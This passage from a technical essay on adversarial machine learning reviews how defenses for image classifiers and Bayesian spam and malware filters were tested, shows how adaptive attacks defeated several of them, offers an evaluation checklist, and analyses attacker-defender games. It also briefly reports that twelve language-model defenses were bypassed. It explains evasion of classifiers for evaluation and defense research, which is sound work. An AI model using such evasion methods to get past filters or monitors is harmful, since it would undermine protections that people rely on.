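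One of the nine defenses from 2018 resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these arrangements, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on many more arrangements "computationally impossible", but Athalye and his coauthors averaged over the random arrangements and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

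AB-ACRA has both complications, because its sampling is random and the step that keeps or discards each sample has no useful gradient. An off-the-shelf gradient attack would probably do badly against it even if the filter were weak.

### When adaptive tests mislead

Defenders responded to these results by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke them all. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

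Six of the cases show what went wrong. The figures are accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10. The limit on the attack was about a third as large for the first defense as for the others.

| Defense | Why the original test misled | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | The attacks stopped after too few steps | 48% | 0% |
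| Several networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code | Rounding errors spoiled the gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| A network designed to have useless gradients, plus adversarial training | The testers relied on gradients and on attacks copied from other networks | 50% | 0.16% |
| Mixing each image with random other images | The testers averaged finished attacks, not gradients | about 57% | 44% |
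| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image, plus adversarial training | The attack didn't average over the random deletions | 50% | 32% |
| A separate detector for each class | The attack pursued the wrong objective | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues first weakened the group of differing networks by changing the settings of an existing attack. Tripling the size of each step reduced the group's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack from new starting points reduced it to 7%. They then switched to a different published attack, which eventually brought the accuracy to zero.

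The separate detectors were a harder case. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to hold, and they write that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The class whose detector gives the highest score wins. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attacker can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the winning class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all the others.

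Mixing images with random others turned out to add almost nothing, since the same network without the mixing had 42.5% accuracy under attack.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that there can be a standard set of attacks that could settle whether a defense is robust. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, had covered four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely.

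### Training against attacks that keep changing

One of the nine defenses from 2018 did hold up well. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a many-step attack against the current version of the network for each batch of training images, then trained the network to label the attacked images correctly before moving to the next batch. This is the standard form of adversarial training.

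A network trained on fixed attacks can learn to recognize those attacks without becoming harder to fool. The two detectors that caught 98% of a strong attack's images were trained this way, and both failed once the attacker took them into account. Attacks generated during training can also be too narrow. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack and a generous limit on how much it could change each image, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this attack produces but had no resistance to many-step attacks.

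Another defense from the 2018 conference involved training a network partly on attacks against an earlier network and partly on one-step attacks. The network had about 15% accuracy under a strong attack with half the usual limit. As a rough comparison, adversarial training with a many-step attack gave over 70% at the same limit.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds changes that are nearly as bad as the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but for any given image the resulting errors were almost equally large, with no outliers. This suggests that a better gradient attack wouldn't find much worse changes, although it doesn't rule out a rare one.

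Madry and his coauthors trained a CIFAR-10 network that labeled 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and Athalye and his coauthors could not invalidate that claim. The training that made the network robust also lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the changes it was trained on. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 89% against changes at the size limit used in training but dropped sharply just beyond it. Athalye and his coauthors also note that training on small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against attacks under a different constraint, such as a cap on the total size of the change.

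Adding another defense can make adversarial training less effective. A network that combined adversarial training with random pixel deletion had 32% accuracy under attack, while a network of the same design with adversarial training alone had over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used to train the combined network was probably too weak to find the worst changes, so the network never learned to resist them.

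According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in tests but is still hard to scale to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and is ineffective against kinds of attack not used in training. The paper concludes that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

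The defense that Gallego and colleagues apply during training recomputes its attacks as the network changes, so it avoids the main weakness of fixed attacks. However, its randomized attacks are not always the most damaging.

### A checklist

The lessons from image classifiers carry over to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed twelve recent defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the twelve had originally reported rates near zero.

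Carlini and colleagues published a long list of checks in 2019, each of which would have exposed a flaw in several published tests. A shorter version, which also draws on the other papers, applies to any defense, including one built on an attacker distribution:

1. **State the claim precisely.** Nobody can test the claim that a spam filter "is robust". They can test the claim that it blocks 90% of spam when the sender knows the filter and may add up to five words.
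2. **Give the attacker the whole defense.** This includes the trained weights, any detectors and any attacker distribution, but not future random draws.
3. **Design an attack for this defense.** It should target all the parts together, and getting closer to its objective should always mean getting closer to a wrong verdict.
4. **Average over any randomness at every step.** If the attack fails even when the tester fixes the random draw, the attack itself is probably faulty.
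5. **Check that the attack works.** Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. Loosening the limit should help the attacker, and removing it should let him succeed every time. White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random changes.
6. **Count the worst result for each input.** If one attack fools the classifier on 30% of inputs and another fools it on a different 30%, its accuracy is at most 40%, not 70%.
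7. **Compare it with simpler options.** These include the undefended model and, where possible, adversarial training alone, under equally strong attacks with the same limit. The tester should also report errors on untouched inputs, since a filter that blocks all mail stops every spammer.

A static test is useful as a first step, because a defense that fails it needs no further testing. One objection to the rest of the checklist is that a worst-case test is a poor measure of how a defense performs against ordinary attackers. Carlini and colleagues themselves concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly.

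They also warn that a useless defense could pass every check on their list. A good result means a competent attempt to break the defense failed, and it becomes more convincing as other people try and fail. Attempts by others were uncommon in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-testing existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

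## Which attackers have these Bayesian defenses been tested against?

The tests of ACRA, AB-ACRA and the training-time defense used spam, malware and images of handwritten digits. The papers describe the attackers in the spam and malware tests as a "worst case". An attacker is a worst case only if he is trying to get past the defense under test, so it matters which number he tried to lower in each test and whether the defense based its decision on that number.

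### Spam with one added word

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on a public dataset that records which of 54 words appear in each of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. The spammer could add at most one word to each message. They compared ACRA with the naive Bayes filter it builds on.

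| Filter | Spam in the test | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unaltered | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | Altered | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| ACRA | Altered | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

The 6.8% of legitimate email that naive Bayes blocked is a corrected figure. Both the review by Rios Insua and colleagues and the original ACRA paper print the rate as 0.680. About 61% of the emails are legitimate, so a filter that blocked 68% of those and missed 19% of the spam would be right only 51% of the time. A rate of 0.068 gives an accuracy of 88.4% on unaltered mail and 76.2% on altered mail, which matches the printed accuracies almost exactly, so the decimal point must have been misplaced. ACRA did block less legitimate mail than naive Bayes, but the rate fell from about 7% to 2%, not from 68%.

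ACRA did better under attack than naive Bayes did without one. In 1,000 emails, ACRA would miss about 70 spam messages and block 12 legitimate ones, while naive Bayes on unaltered mail would miss 75 and block 41. Nearly all of the advantage comes from blocking less legitimate mail. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that modelling an adversary acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also suggest that ACRA does better because it treats undisguised messages as more likely to be legitimate. The spammers in the test disguised their messages, which gave ACRA a clue that naive Bayes didn't have. A spammer who knew about this clue could stop providing it.

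### Who was the spammer?

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA against a simulated spammer whose parameters were the averages of ACRA's attacker distribution. For instance, the spammer's penalty for adding a word was 0.5, the middle of the range that the defender assumed. The test's design therefore ensured that the defender's forecast was centered on the actual attacker.

The spammer in Naveiro and colleagues' test had gray-box knowledge. He knew the word frequencies that the filter had learned but had no access to the rule that would judge his message. Naveiro and colleagues call him a worst case because he knows the "true value" of the probability that the filter will block each version of his message. However, the value they gave him is $r$, the defender's rough guess at his beliefs, which leaves out the forecast that ACRA uses to classify messages.

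This can change which message he sends. If $r$ is 98% for the bare message "pills" and 90% for "pills meeting", a spammer who relies on $r$ adds "meeting", and ACRA blocks the message. A spammer who could run ACRA might find that it delivers the bare message, because it assigns a very low probability to anyone sending that. The spammer in the test would never try the bare message, because it is his worst option according to $r$.

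Naive Bayes wasn't tested against an attack designed for it either. Both filters received the same altered emails, so the 76.1% may also make naive Bayes look better than it is.

### Does the uncertainty itself help?

Naveiro and colleagues varied the defender's uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs by changing $k$, the fraction that sets the spread of the defender's beta distributions. ACRA's accuracy fell as $k$ rose, as it missed more spam and blocked more legitimate mail. When the forecast is centered correctly, more uncertainty only makes it less precise. ACRA's gain in the main test came from predicting the spammer correctly.

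In a second experiment, where uncertainty was more likely to help, Naveiro and colleagues perturbed the spammer's beliefs and compared ACRA with a game-theoretic version that treats those beliefs as known exactly. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the two did about equally well, except that ACRA did worse if its distribution was too wide. ACRA did better when the spammer's beliefs were far from the assumed ones. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the perturbations came from beta distributions, the family ACRA assumes, and above 87% when they came from a uniform distribution.

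The uniform version is the fairer test, and 87% is decent evidence that ACRA tolerates mistakes about what a spammer believes. However, the disturbances moved the spammer's estimate up or down at random for each message, as if he were confused about the filter. A white-box spammer also departs from the defender's forecast, but toward whatever the filter lets through. Naveiro and colleagues also left the spammer's gains, costs and one-word limit as the defender assumed them.

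### More words and other classifiers

Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add two words and tested two more email collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. To save time, ACRA summed over a sample half the size of the set of possible originals. The last column gives the accuracy of having no filter, calculated from the share of legitimate mail implied by the reported error rates.

| Collection | Naive Bayes | ACRA | Delivering everything |
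|---|---|---|---|
| The original 4,601 emails | 72.4% | 90.4% | 61% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | about 75% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | about 83% |

On the two new collections, naive Bayes missed all the spam and blocked some legitimate messages. That is worse than having no filter, so it was easy to beat. ACRA also beat having no filter, by about 8 and 13 percentage points, although on Enron-Spam it missed 31% of the spam and blocked 13% of the legitimate mail.

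For AB-ACRA, Naveiro gives results with four classifiers on the original emails, again with added innocent words:

| Classifier | Unaltered mail | Altered mail, no defense | Altered mail, defended during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

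The defense restored nearly all of the accuracy that logistic regression had lost, but just over half of the random forest's loss and only a third of the neural network's. The random forest was the most accurate of the four classifiers on unaltered mail but ended up ten points behind naive Bayes. These results are disappointing for a method meant to protect stronger classifiers, especially because the simulated spammers' beliefs were centered on those of the spammer in the test.

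The training-time defense did better on the same emails. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) applied it to a logistic regression and a neural network. With the defense, the models correctly classified 94.6% and 96.0% of altered emails, respectively, compared with 93.1% and 93.7% of unaltered emails before it was applied. These figures aren't directly comparable with Naveiro's because Gallego Alcalá had changed the training algorithm.

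Here too a defended classifier does better under attack than an undefended one does without an attack, and Gallego Alcalá offers the same explanation, regularization. Gallego Alcalá doesn't report the defended classifiers' accuracy on unaltered mail, which would help to check this explanation. A spammer can always choose to change nothing, so a competent attack can't leave a filter more accurate than it is on unaltered mail. If the defended classifiers score 97% on unaltered mail, regularization is plausible. If they score 93%, the attack made them more accurate, and they had probably learned to spot the added words, much as the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had learned the marks of particular attacks.

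### Malware with one changed feature

An early version of Gallego and colleagues' *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) reports the malware test. Each program has 76 recorded features, and the attacker may change one of them. AB-ACRA reached an accuracy of 0.66 on the altered programs, compared with 0.52 for both the undefended classifier and a simple heuristic defense.

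The heuristic assumes that every program one change away from the observed one is equally likely to be the original. It takes an unweighted average of the undefended classifier's outputs on those programs, whereas AB-ACRA would weight the outputs using its model of the attacker.

The "worst case" attacker in this test estimates his chance of detection by averaging the undefended classifier's output over neighboring programs, which is the same rule the heuristic uses. He therefore has, in effect, a white-box attack on the heuristic. The experiment then tests AB-ACRA on the programs this attack produces.

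A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the attacker can turn his program into version A or version B, each version has three possible originals, and a defense blocks anything above 50%. AB-ACRA rates the first original as by far the most likely and gives it 80% of the weight.

| | Undefended classifier on the three originals | Plain average | AB-ACRA's average |
|---|---|---|---|
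| Version A | 90%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Version B | 45%, 60%, 60% | 55% | 48% |

The attacker in the test looks at the plain averages and picks version A, which gets past the heuristic but not AB-ACRA. Each defense lets one version through, so AB-ACRA looks clearly better only because the attacker aimed at the heuristic. If he had aimed at AB-ACRA, he would have picked version B and the ranking would have reversed.

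So the 14-point gap between AB-ACRA and the heuristic is weak evidence of which is harder to evade. The gap between AB-ACRA and the undefended classifier is somewhat better evidence, because the attack targets neither of them exactly. But the attack is still closer to targeting the undefended classifier, whose outputs the attacker averages. AB-ACRA misjudged a third of the programs even though the attack was not designed against it.

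### Handwritten digits

For images, Gallego Alcalá trained a small two-layer network on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits and tested it on another 10,000. The undefended network gets 99% right when it isn't attacked. Gallego Alcalá compared it with one network with ordinary adversarial training and another with the training-time Bayesian defense, and attacked all three with the one-step fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training.

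The Bayesian version was the most accurate under both attacks, and its lead grew as the attacks became stronger. This is in some ways the best of the tests, because the attacks follow the gradients of a trained network and the baseline is adversarial training, which is much harder to beat than an undefended classifier.

How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the kind of adversarial training it uses. Gallego Alcalá explains adversarial training using its one-step form. If the comparison also uses that form, the baseline may be weak, especially against the many-step attack.

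There is also a question about what the attacks aimed at. Since the defended classifier averages over $K$ sets of weights, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_K$, an attacker who wants to lower the average probability of the correct label $y$ should follow the gradient of that average:

$$\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y\mid x,\beta_k)\Big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x,\beta_k),\qquad w_k=\frac{p(y\mid x,\beta_k)}{\sum_j p(y\mid x,\beta_j)}.$$

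The attacker computes one gradient for each set of weights and gives the most influence to gradients from the sets that still classify the digit correctly. With the five sets that Gallego Alcalá used for spam, this takes five times as much computation as attacking one network, which is still very little for networks this small. But Gallego Alcalá writes both attacks for a single set of weights and doesn't specify whether the attacker averaged over all of them. If the attacker used only one set, the altered images were designed to fool only one network in the group, and it would be unsurprising that the group resisted them.

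The weakness of the attacks is another reason for caution. At the strongest setting of the one-step attack, the undefended network still got about half of the digits right, whereas a good attack with a generous limit should bring its accuracy close to zero. The ranking might change under stronger attacks.

### The tests against the checklist

These tests limit the attacker to one or two added words, one changed feature, or a stated attack strength, but the conclusions drawn from them are broader. In the published version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues write that they can "robustify statistical classification algorithms against malicious attacks", without saying which attackers they mean.

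| Check | ACRA on spam | AB-ACRA on malware | Training-time defense on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker have the whole defense? | No, only its word frequencies | No, only the undefended classifier | Not specified |
| Does the attack aim at the defense's own verdict? | No, at $r$ | No, at the heuristic's average | Perhaps at one set of weights out of several |
| Does the attack average over the defense's randomness? | Hardly matters with 1,000 simulations | No | The weights are fixed after training |
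| What is the hardest baseline? | A game-theoretic version of ACRA | The plain average | Adversarial training |

The checklist also includes whether a looser limit helps the attacker, as it should. On the digits it did. On spam, going from one added word to two raised the share that naive Bayes missed from 50% to 60%, but the share that ACRA missed went from 19.9% to 18.7%, with half of the originals in both cases. That drop is within the noise, and the comparison isn't clean, because the defender presumably updated ACRA to expect two words. Still, a second word should help a spammer who is trying to beat ACRA, and it didn't help this one, as one would expect if his attack wasn't aimed at ACRA.

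These tests may still have suited the designers' own purposes. A spammer who knows roughly how common each word is in spam may be a good model of a real spammer, and ACRA works well against him, but it is a mistake to call him a worst case.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack on the complete decision rule of ACRA or AB-ACRA. The closest work is by members of the same research group. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) develop gradient-based attacks on models that average over uncertain weights. One kind of attack shifts a particular prediction, and the other distorts the model's whole distribution of predictions. These attacks look well suited to the training-time defense, which also averages over uncertain weights. They don't directly fit ACRA, where the uncertainty is about the attacker and the inputs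 record whether each word is present or absent.

For ACRA, the missing experiment could be done by trying every possible attack, without gradients. A spammer who may add one of 54 words has at most 55 versions of any message to choose from, including the unaltered one. He can run ACRA on all of them and send any version that it lets through. The test set contains about 450 spam messages, so a tester would need at most 25,000 classifications, less than a quarter of the 115,000 that Naveiro and colleagues ran for each setting of their experiment. Because the search covers every option the spammer has, it would give ACRA's exact robust accuracy under the one-word limit.

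## What happens when the attacker knows the defender's model of attackers?

A spammer who tries every version of his message on ACRA doesn't need to understand Bayesian statistics or know how the defender derived her rule.

A deterministic rule is a function $c$ that gives every possible message a verdict. If $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of versions that the spammer can make of his message $x$, he gets through whenever

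$$c(x') = \text{deliver} \quad \text{for some } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x).$$

The attacker distribution doesn't appear in this condition. It influenced which messages $c$ delivers, but a defender who guessed the same $c$ would be just as safe from this spammer. Publishing the distribution alongside the rule therefore leaves the defender no less safe than publishing the rule alone. As Banks and colleagues point out, an attacker who observes the defender's choice doesn't need to know her beliefs or aims. The distribution helps him only if he doesn't know the rule, because he can then use it to reconstruct the rule.

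The defender's distribution over attackers can still help her choose a better rule, even if attackers know the distribution. Whether it does depends on what she assumes attackers will do once they see the rule.

### A filter for three forms of message

Suppose emails come in three forms: a single large image (A), text with a link (B) and plain text (C). One email in five is spam. The defender's loss is 4 for each spam message she misses and 1 for each legitimate message she blocks. She has a forecast of how often spammers use each form, but a spammer can put his advertisement in any of them.

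| Form | Share of legitimate mail | Forecast share of spam | Expected cost of delivering it | Expected cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 0.2 × 20% × 4 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 10% × 1 = 0.08 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The Bayes rule is the rule with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. Here it picks the action with the lower expected loss in each row, so it blocks A and B and delivers C. The defender expects to lose 0.08 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.48 per email. Without a filter, she would expect to lose 0.80.

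If every spammer reads the rule and switches to C, she loses 0.08 + 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.12. That is worse than having no filter, because the filter still blocks 40% of legitimate mail but no longer stops any spam.

Choosing a different forecast would not remove this weakness. With these costs, the Bayes rule blocks a form when its forecast share of spam is larger than its share of legitimate mail. Both columns add up to 100%, so the spam share can't be larger in every row. Apart from ties, every forecast therefore leaves open at least one form that the defender expected spammers to use less than other people do, and a white-box attacker will use it.

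### Average loss, minimax value and worst case

The three numbers in the example, 0.48, 0.80 and 1.12, come in an order that holds in general. Write $L(d,a)$ for the defender's loss when she uses rule $d$ and attackers do $a$. Let $\pi$ be her distribution over what attackers do, and let $d_\pi$ be the Bayes rule for $\pi$. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,L(d_\pi,a)}_{\text{average loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_d \max_a L(d,a)}_{\text{minimax value}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_a L(d_\pi,a)}_{\text{worst-case loss}}.$$

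The minimax value in the middle is the smallest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, proves the ordering for statistical estimates, and the proof carries over directly:

1. For any rule $d$, the average loss over $\pi$ is at most the largest loss, because an average can't be larger than the largest value in it.
2. The Bayes rule has the smallest average loss of all rules. Its average is therefore no larger than the worst-case loss of any rule, including the minimax rule. This gives the inequality on the left.
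3. The minimax value is the smallest worst-case loss among all rules, and the Bayes rule is one of them. This gives the inequality on the right.

If a defender reports the average loss of her Bayes rule under her prior, that number is no higher than the lowest worst-case loss any defense could guarantee. Against an attacker who finds the worst case, the Bayes rule does no better than the minimax rule.

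The minimax value in the example is 0.80. Suppose spammers imitate legitimate mail perfectly, using A, B and C 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. A message's form then carries no information about whether it is spam. Delivering a form adds exactly as much loss as blocking it, so every rule loses 0.80, even one that decides at random. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller loss, and having no filter loses exactly 0.80 whatever spammers do.

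Statisticians call the 10–30–60 mix a least favorable prior, meaning the distribution that makes even the best rule's average loss as high as possible. Hoff compares it to a game in which the defender picks a rule and her adversary picks the distribution. A defender could use the least favorable prior as her attacker distribution, and her method would then be Bayesian in form. But she would have chosen it for its harmfulness, and it would no longer express her beliefs about spammers.

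Hoff also says that a Bayes rule is minimax if its average loss equals its worst-case loss. He calls this condition very restrictive because it requires a distribution that puts all its probability on the cases where the rule does worst. For the spam filter, the defender would have to expect every spammer to make the most damaging reply to her rule. An honest forecast of a mixed population of spammers will rarely meet this condition.

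The minimax rule also has a drawback, as Hoff's example of estimating a coin's chance of heads shows. With 100 tosses, the minimax estimate has an average squared error of about 0.0021 for every coin. The ordinary estimate, the share of heads observed, has an error of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The minimax estimate is better only for coins with a chance of heads between about 29% and 71%. A statistician who expects heavily biased coins would be accepting larger errors on them to guard against coins she probably won't see. The drawback is greater in the email example, because the minimax rules there are to deliver everything or to block everything.

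The Bayes rule has one guarantee that doesn't depend on an accurate forecast. Banks and colleagues report that if the forecast gives every attack some probability, no other rule can do at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. This guarantee is weak, since all eight ways to choose which forms to block in the email example meet it, including the filter that blocks only plain text.

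### Attackers who stay put and attackers who respond

The 20–60–20 forecast gives the share of spam in each form and keeps those shares the same whatever the filter does. A defender can also write down a distribution over types of attacker and describe how each type responds to the filter.

Suppose that 60% of spammers always send images, perhaps because they bought the same software and never look at the results. The other 40% study the actual filter and use any form that gets through. The defender can now work out her loss for each rule:

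| Forms blocked | Loss from blocked legitimate mail | Loss from missed spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The three rules missing from the table all deliver A and block something else, and each loses more than 1. Blocking only A loses the least, 0.40. Publishing this rule changes nothing, because the 40% have already studied it and the 60% won't read it.

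In this case, a distribution over attackers halves the defender's loss even though every attacker can inspect the filter. The gain comes entirely from the 60% of attackers who don't respond to the filter. The others add 0.32 to her loss whichever forms she blocks, as long as she leaves one open. She should therefore ignore them when deciding what to block, and block a form only if the unresponsive spammers who use it make up a larger share of all spammers than the form does of legitimate mail. For form A, those shares are 60% and 10%.

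She could still be wrong about the 60%. If all spammers adapt, blocking A loses 0.88, which is 0.08 more than having no filter. She risks that 0.08 to gain 0.40, and the filter is worth having as long as more than 10% of all spammers keep sending images. The original rule, which blocked A and B, was a much worse bet because it could gain 0.32 or lose 0.32.

The defender can't tell from data collected before the filter which kind of distribution she needs. Suppose that last month, with no filter in place, 60% of spam was images and 40% was text with links. If she treats these shares as fixed, she blocks A and B and expects to lose 0.32. But if the 40% who sent links are the ones who adapt, they switch to plain text and she loses 0.64. A defender with the same data who modelled their response would have blocked only A and lost 0.40.

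The opposite mistake is to assume that every attacker responds. The defender would then settle for 0.80 and give up the 0.40 that she could have saved. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) makes a similar point about games in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy. The optimal strategy against an attacker who always best-responds is no longer suitable against one who is stubborn, for instance because he observes poorly or copies other attackers.

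Sometimes the defender can't put a probability on the share of each attacker type but can put limits on it. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines a model of opponents with limited reasoning with robust optimization, a family of methods for this kind of uncertainty. In the email example, a defender who is sure only that at least 30% of spammers will keep sending images knows that blocking A loses at most 0.08 + 0.8 × 70% = 0.64. This guarantee is better than the minimax value of 0.80 because she uses knowledge about attackers that the minimax rule leaves out.

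### Committing to a defense in public

Game theorists call the sequential defend-attack model a Stackelberg game. In the Bayesian version, the defender commits to a defense without knowing which type of attacker she faces. If type $l$ has probability $p_l$ and makes the reply $a_l^*(d)$ when it sees defense $d$, the defender chooses

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_l p_l\, \psi_D\big(a_l^*(d),\, d\big),$$

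where $\psi_D$ is again her expected utility. The email example with 60% and 40% is a small game of this kind, if one counts the stubborn spammers as a type whose best reply is always to send images.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, present an algorithm for such games, which they built into a scheduling system under test at Los Angeles International Airport. The attacker there may know how often guards patrol each place, though not where they will be on a given day. Paruchuri and colleagues also show that being observed can be an advantage, using a game with these payoffs (the defender's first):

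| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides move at once, the defender plays top, which is better for her whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and plays left, so the defender gets 2. If she visibly commits to bottom, the attacker does better by playing right, and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between top and bottom, he still plays right, and she gets 3.5 on average.

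The defender gains from being observed because the attacker's best reply happens to suit her. In the email example it doesn't, because a spammer who learns the rule can only do her more harm. In security, the most likely way for the attacker's best reply to suit the defender is deterrence, when he sees the defense and decides not to attack.

*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of deterrence. A company worth €7 million chooses among ten security protocols, numbered 0 to 9. An attack succeeds with a probability of 50% at level 0, 10% at level 7, 5% at level 8 and 1% at level 9. A successful attack earns the hacker €1.97 million, and a failed one costs him €0.53 million. His utility is the exponential of his gain in millions of euros, which makes him risk-seeking. Not attacking gives him a utility of 1. Attacking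 gives him an expected utility of about 1.25 at level 7 but only 0.92 at level 8, so he attacks only at levels 0 to 7. The company does best by choosing level 8 and letting the hacker know.

The company can improve on this answer by using a distribution over attackers. At level 8 the hacker only just prefers to stay away, so if the company's model of him is slightly wrong, he may attack after all. The company may, for example, be unsure what chance of success he sees. Ekin and colleagues provide beta distributions for this uncertainty, centered on the company's own estimates. With these distributions and the rest of the example unchanged, about 25% of simulated hackers attack at level 8 but only about 0.2% at level 9. Level 9 is now the better choice, even though it costs €50,000 more.

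The hacker in this example sees the defense and makes his best reply to it. The company still gains from modelling its uncertainty about him, because he cares about costs and the company knows roughly how much. But the calculation would mislead a company whose attacker has a grudge and doesn't mind losing money.

All of this assumes that attackers observe the defense. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) calls the usual Stackelberg solution appropriate only when the attacker carries out surveillance, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) says that when the defender doesn't know whether the attacker does so, it is unclear which model to use. One option is to assign a probability to the attacker learning of the defender's countermeasures before acting, as *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information* (Rothschild, McLay and Guikema, 2012) does.

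The same idea works for the email filter. Suppose a share $r$ of spammers see the rule and respond to it, while the rest use the forms in the original proportions of 20–60–20. Blocking A and B then gives a loss of $0.48 + 0.64r$. This is the best rule as long as $r$ is below one half, and above that the defender is better off with no filter. A white-box test assumes that $r$ is 1, but its value in practice depends on real attackers.

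### Reasoning one level further

A defender who expects attackers to respond could try to predict the response and prepare for it. In level-$k$ models, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

In the email example, level-0 spammers use the three forms in proportions of 20–60–20. The table shows the defender's further steps of reasoning. When a reply leaves spammers with two equally good forms, she guesses that they will use A.

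| Defender's level | What she expects spammers to do | Forms she blocks | Loss she expects | Reply one level up | Loss after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the 20–60–20 mix | A and B | 0.48 | Use C | 1.12 |
| 3 | Use C | C | 0.48 | Use A or B | 1.28 |
| 5 | Use A | A | 0.08 | Use B or C | 0.88 |

At every level of reasoning, an attacker who reasons one step further gets all his spam through, and the defender ends up worse off than with no filter. Reasoning further doesn't give her a safe rule, because each new rule leaves a different form of spam unblocked.

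Dalvi and colleagues built their 2004 classifier through the same kind of sequence. According to Naveiro and colleagues, Dalvi's group started with the best classifier for untouched data, found the best attack on it, then found the best classifier against that attack, and so on. They did this to avoid computing a full equilibrium, which is too complex in most such games.

Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That would be a good reason to stop at level 3 if attackers had to infer the defense, but a white-box attacker can read the finished rule and respond to it. This puts him one level above the defender, however many levels she models.

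A mixture of levels has the same problem. Banks and colleagues suggest that an analyst who doesn't know how her opponent thinks could divide her probability among several kinds of reasoning, such as a third each on level 0, level 1 and an equilibrium strategy. The mixture protects her better against mistakes about ordinary opponents. But if she has worked out in advance what each kind of opponent will do, the mixture is still a forecast of fixed behavior and produces a fixed rule.

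The defender can also learn from experience. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a learning system that keeps several models of its opponent and, after each move, gives more weight to the model that fits the move. This should work well against an opponent whose habits are fixed or change slowly. An attacker who knows the updating procedure can calculate the current weights before each move and respond to the rule the defender is about to use.

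It also matters why an attacker stops at a low level. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), a theoretical paper on level-$k$ models, distinguishes hard limits on how far a player can reason from the player's beliefs about the other side. Suppose two spammers both send images, one because he can't do anything else and the other because he believes the filter is naive. They look identical in the defender's data, but only the second will change his behavior when he learns what the filter does. A defender who wants her forecast to stay accurate after it is published has to base it on what attackers can't or won't do, rather than on what they currently believe about her.

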